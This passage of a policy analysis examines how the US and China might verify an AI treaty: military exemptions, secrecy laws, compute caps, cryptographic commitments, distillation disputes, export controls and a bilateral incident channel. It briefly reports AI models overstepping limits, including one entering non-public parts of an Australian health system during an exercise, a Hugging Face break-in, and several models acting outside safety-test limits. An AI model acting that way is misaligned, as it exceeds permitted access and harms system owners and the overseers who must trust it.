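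Governments might still agree to include military AI in a treaty. The European texts mainly cover product safety and people's rights, and a state that exempts its army from them loses nothing to a rival. Under an arms control treaty, a government gets something in return for opening its own military sites.

The United States has kept ways to refuse inspections even under treaties it has joined. The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The American version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol excludes activities "with direct national security significance". If an AI treaty let each government decide alone which sites to exclude on national security grounds, a government could carry out forbidden training at the sites it had excluded.

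Secrecy laws also restrict what individuals may tell an inspector. China broadened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover documents and data that bear on national security, without defining those terms precisely. An engineer at a Chinese AI company could reasonably fear prosecution for answering a foreigner's questions. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, so a company in California might need a licence to show a Chinese inspector certain documents. A treaty that relies on interviews and records would require each country to change these laws or grant exceptions.

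One arrangement in the EU's AI Act could help. When police or immigration authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documents stay on the authorities' premises, and only supervisors with a security clearance may read them. This works within a country because the same state clears the supervisors and runs the police. A government would not give a rival's inspectors an ordinary clearance, but it might let a joint team read a few agreed documents in a guarded room.

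### Secret sites and secret work

A classified programme is government work whose existence or contents are secret by law. A verifier will not know to ask about the building if the programme's existence is secret. If only the contents are secret, the verifier knows where the building is and may know how many chips it holds, but not what the chips are used for.

A secret site makes the count of chips unreliable. The verifier can only search for the site from outside, by looking for missing chips, unexplained cooling equipment or people who know about it. Until the verifier finds the site, it can only roughly estimate the maximum amount of forbidden training that might be taking place.

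At a known site, the verifier can calculate the worst case. The cap of 10^26 operations corresponds to about 69 million chip-hours. A military data centre with 4,000 declared chips has about 35 million chip-hours a year, so even if the army used all of them for forbidden training, it would get only halfway to the cap in that time. With 8,000 chips, it could reach the cap. A treaty could therefore let each side keep a small number of chips out of inspectors' sight, provided inspectors could confirm the number.

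American inspectors stayed outside the missile plant at Votkinsk and confirmed what left it. Inspectors could watch the doors of a military data centre in the same way to check that no extra chips went in. They would first need to confirm how many chips were already there, perhaps while the chips were switched off and their storage was empty.

The allowance would have to cover all of a country's exempt sites together, because otherwise an army could open ten sites and get ten times the allowance. It would also have to limit total work over several years, because 4,000 chips would finish the forbidden run in two years. The limit should be in operations rather than chips, because the same number of chips would permit more training each time the army replaced them with faster ones.

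Much military AI work would fit within such limits, because armies often use models that companies have already trained. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Inspectors could check how a company trained such a model in its ordinary data centres without learning how soldiers use it. A rule about deployment would be harder to reconcile with military secrecy, because inspectors would have to read what the army asks the model to do.

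But this arrangement would work less well for large military deployments. If an army needed 100,000 chips to run its models, those chips could also complete the forbidden training run in 29 days. The verifier would then need evidence from inside the site, such as power readings that could reveal the pattern of a training run, or confirmation that the cabling between groups of chips stays within a limit. Governments have less reason to accept such checks at a military site than anywhere else, and Chinese and American planners may each expect to need such a site.

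Secret work can also take place in a known commercial building. The Pentagon rents computing services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology. In a shared building, an exemption for military computing would cover some racks and not others, and operators could move jobs between them in seconds. The exemption would be easier to verify if each government kept its secret work in separate buildings, as Harack and colleagues recommend for other sensitive equipment.

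### A weakness in the internet's cryptography

AI companies can also produce knowledge that governments want to keep secret. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before they told the public in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026.

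The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Publishing the methods could let others attack systems that still use the weak algorithms, which will take time to replace. But the companies disclosed enough for people to protect themselves. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which mathematicians designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

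The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, had already urged the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency too saw no immediate threat.

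Britain's confirmation gave the public more than the companies' word to rely on, without revealing the method. In this way it resembles the green light on an information barrier. But it depends on trust that Britain and the United States have built by sharing secret intelligence since the Second World War. A rival government would want to examine the mathematics itself, and would then know how to use the weakness.

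A government that finds a security flaw can tell other countries, which lets them repair it, or keep it secret, which may allow an intelligence agency to read their messages. In the United States, agencies weigh these two interests through a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An international rule requiring states to share every dangerous discovery made with AI would take that choice away from them, and a verifier would find it very hard to establish that a state had kept nothing back.

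The discovery also matters for verification equipment. If one government secretly knew how to forge the signatures used in location checks, it could make a chip appear to be where it was not. If it could find two records with the same hash, it could commit to one and later show inspectors either.

Because the companies named no algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect any of these tools. The statement that the post-quantum standards are safe is somewhat reassuring, because one of those standards builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, including SHA-256, which many verification designs would use. But the signatures do not rely on exactly the same property of the hash as a commitment does, so the statement does not guarantee that commitments are safe.

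Negotiators can make the equipment less dependent on any one formula. An operator could hash each record twice, once with SHA-256 and once with SM3, a Chinese national standard, and send the verifier both results. To cheat, the operator would need two different records that gave the same results under both formulas, so each government would have to trust only one of the formulas. The operator should also mix a long random number into every record before hashing it, because a weakness in either formula might otherwise reveal something about the contents. The treaty should also let engineers replace a formula quickly, since AI may find more such weaknesses.

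### Accusations of copying, and controls on both sides

Developers can use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute between the United States and China is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission, by sending it huge numbers of questions through ordinary accounts.

American complaints had been growing all year. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Before the presidents' meeting in Beijing in May, President Trump's science adviser alleged in a memo that Chinese entities were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with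 Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China rejected the accusation as "groundless". It has also accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

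American companies can see which accounts sent the questions, but a large number of suspicious questions does not by itself show who was behind an account or what they did with the answers. The Chinese developers' training data would be much better evidence. In principle, a sealed facility like the one described earlier could search that data for answers that the American companies had logged, and report only whether it found any. Neither government has proposed this. China would have to open its companies' most valuable records to test an accusation it rejects, and the American companies would have to supply their own logs.

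The dispute makes both governments more cautious about inspections in general, whether or not their suspicions are true. An American official who believes that Chinese firms are already copying models will see a visit by Chinese inspectors as another chance to copy them. A Chinese official who believes that Washington wants to hold China back will suspect that American inspectors are looking for targets for the next round of sanctions.

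Both countries also limit technology exports. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American curbs on AI chips, on top of existing restrictions, were among the strains on the relationship in November.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of the aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's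 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls could obstruct verification even if both governments wanted it. A neutral data centre in a third country might need a Chinese model to re-run a Chinese developer's work, and sending the model there could count as a restricted overseas deployment. Supplying American chips to a centre in China would require an American licence. An agreement would need standing exemptions for equipment and records used in inspections, with safeguards to prevent anyone from using the exemptions to evade the ordinary controls.

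### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step led to regular talks.

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed a few days later (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first exchange in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Yicai, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.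 Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their summit in Washington later that week. The two governments then published separate descriptions of it, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
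| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts are almost the same apart from the name of the technology. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the difference matters less than it seems. However, a treaty would need a single definition of what it covered, and the two governments did not agree even on a name. Neither text mentions inspections or any other way for each side to check what the other reports.

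At the summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Much about the channel was still undecided. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. On 8 October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to the responsible Chinese authorities without naming them, according to the financial news service Wallstreetcn (2026).

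Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the exchange still had no separate date, and there was no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). China's public summary did not include the work areas Bessent had listed.

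Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, while Trump named "super intelligence" as one area for more cooperation. Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism the leaders had agreed on.

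The public record therefore does not show that officials held a separate meeting for the November exchange. They may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or they may have met without announcing it. Bessent reported only one result from Shenzhen, the understanding on military decisions, and it would be hard to verify because each side would have to inspect the other's weapons and command systems.

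The next opportunity is the December meeting in Miami of the G20, a group of large economies. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expects the presidents to meet again there. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which would also build trust. That is sensible, but it could leave AI near the end of the agenda. Because the dialogue is connected to the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt both, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

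### Why a warning is not verification

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous response by getting the facts to the affected government quickly. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that patient records had been accessed. If a model had done the same to a Chinese ministry's system, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack.

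Chinese models can cause such incidents too. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (Dylan Welch, German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system does not require strategic trust, because it rests on vulnerabilities both countries share. Sun suggests named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, which would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

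But the sender decides what to report, so a government that wants to hide something can stay silent, and verification has to work even then. Suppose a country has a serious AI incident in one year out of five and reports half of them. After a year without a report, the chance that it had an incident falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent. If it reports only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 18 percent, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence that there was no incident.

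An incident is also different from a violation. A company can follow every agreed rule and still lose control of a model for an afternoon. A state can train a forbidden model for months without any accident, so even completely honest incident reporting would not reveal the training.

Even an honest first report may be mistaken. METR's investigators had to return to OpenAI twice to get an adequate account of the Hugging Face break-in, even with the company's help. A government that received only a short message could not tell an incomplete report from a deceptive one. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says the two countries also lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

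An alert system also requires the receiving government to answer. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an attack that Washington called an accident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the alert system was easily achievable but doubted that the two countries would use it effectively, and noted that it did not include private companies. Companies will usually learn of an incident first, and unless they have a duty to tell their own government quickly, that government cannot alert others.

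Swedish workers detected fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. Within five months, governments agreed on a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. States can check these reports against their own radiation measurements. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave traces in the victim's logs, so the victim's country could check a report of the break-in in a similar way. Other countries would have no such evidence of an incident that stayed inside a Chinese or American laboratory.

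A channel could become a small first step towards verification if the two governments attached obligations to it. They could require the reporting side to preserve its records, commit to them cryptographically within a day and answer a fixed list of follow-up questions. For the most serious incidents, a joint team might later examine the records. Even then, the checks would begin only after someone reported an incident or the other side noticed one.

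### What Washington and Beijing want

Trump has said that whoever leads in AI "wins", and argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, but accepted that its harmful elements need careful management. Bessent argues that the two countries can compete and still manage shared dangers. The US administration reviews advanced models before release, under a scheme that Welch calls voluntary in name only. These reviews give the government evidence that a foreign verifier would want, but it has not offered to share it.

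China's government supports international rules in principle. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. But Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could keep its companies from catching up. A cap on training compute could be one such measure. Beijing also opposes agreements that leave it out. On 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles, Yicai (2026) reports. Beijing has not offered foreign inspectors access to its data centres.

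Each government has a reasonable complaint about the other's position. Americans can point out that supporting global governance is easy until someone proposes an inspection. The Chinese can reply that American proposals to slow down often come with a promise to keep China behind. Amodei's September essay, for example, combined cooperation on pacing with tighter limits on chip sales. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the presidents only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The meetings in 2026 made some progress by that modest standard.

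The two countries are also open about different things. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American researchers can test the finished models themselves. American companies usually keep their weights secret, but some have let outside evaluators look at how they work. In a fair exchange, each side might share more of what it now withholds, with Chinese developers revealing more about training and American ones allowing more thorough tests of their finished models.

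### A joint paper and a British proposal

Scholars from both countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues on verification between the United States and China. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The forum also supports a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists.

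The methods from earlier sections fit these labels fairly well. Inspections, interviews and embedded evaluators are forms of oversight, in which people examine what an operator does. Cryptographic commitments and confidential re-runs are closer to proof, because the evidence comes from the calculation itself. Chip registries, network recorders and power meters belong to the infrastructure that AI runs on.

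Shih and colleagues present their work as preparation for more capable systems that may require more ambitious measures. They acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and industry. The paper does not commit either government to anything. It is valuable partly because of who wrote it, since Chinese and American officials are more likely to take an idea seriously if scholars from their own country helped develop it.

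The paper also suggests that the two countries could develop verification tools they both trust by starting with a small cluster that runs only open-weight models and other public software. Each side's engineers could then install the equipment and try to cheat or spy through it, with little at stake if they succeeded. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, similarly thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could slow even that.

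Britain has suggested a broader forum, the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

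The proposal mentions independent checks, which brings it closer to verification than the US-China dialogue has come. How much closer depends on details that governments have yet to negotiate, above all who would do the checking and whether they could enter a company or a data centre. A British auditor hired by a British company would be independent of that company, but would do little to reassure Beijing about an American company.

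The United States and China are both G20 members, so the compact could include the two countries that matter most. But the group works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes binding rules unlikely, and Beijing would want assurances that the checks would not be used to restrict Chinese companies. A compact that both countries would sign might contain only principles.

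Britain's own timetable adds to the difficulty, because it may have to ask other governments to accept independent checks before it has written them into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.
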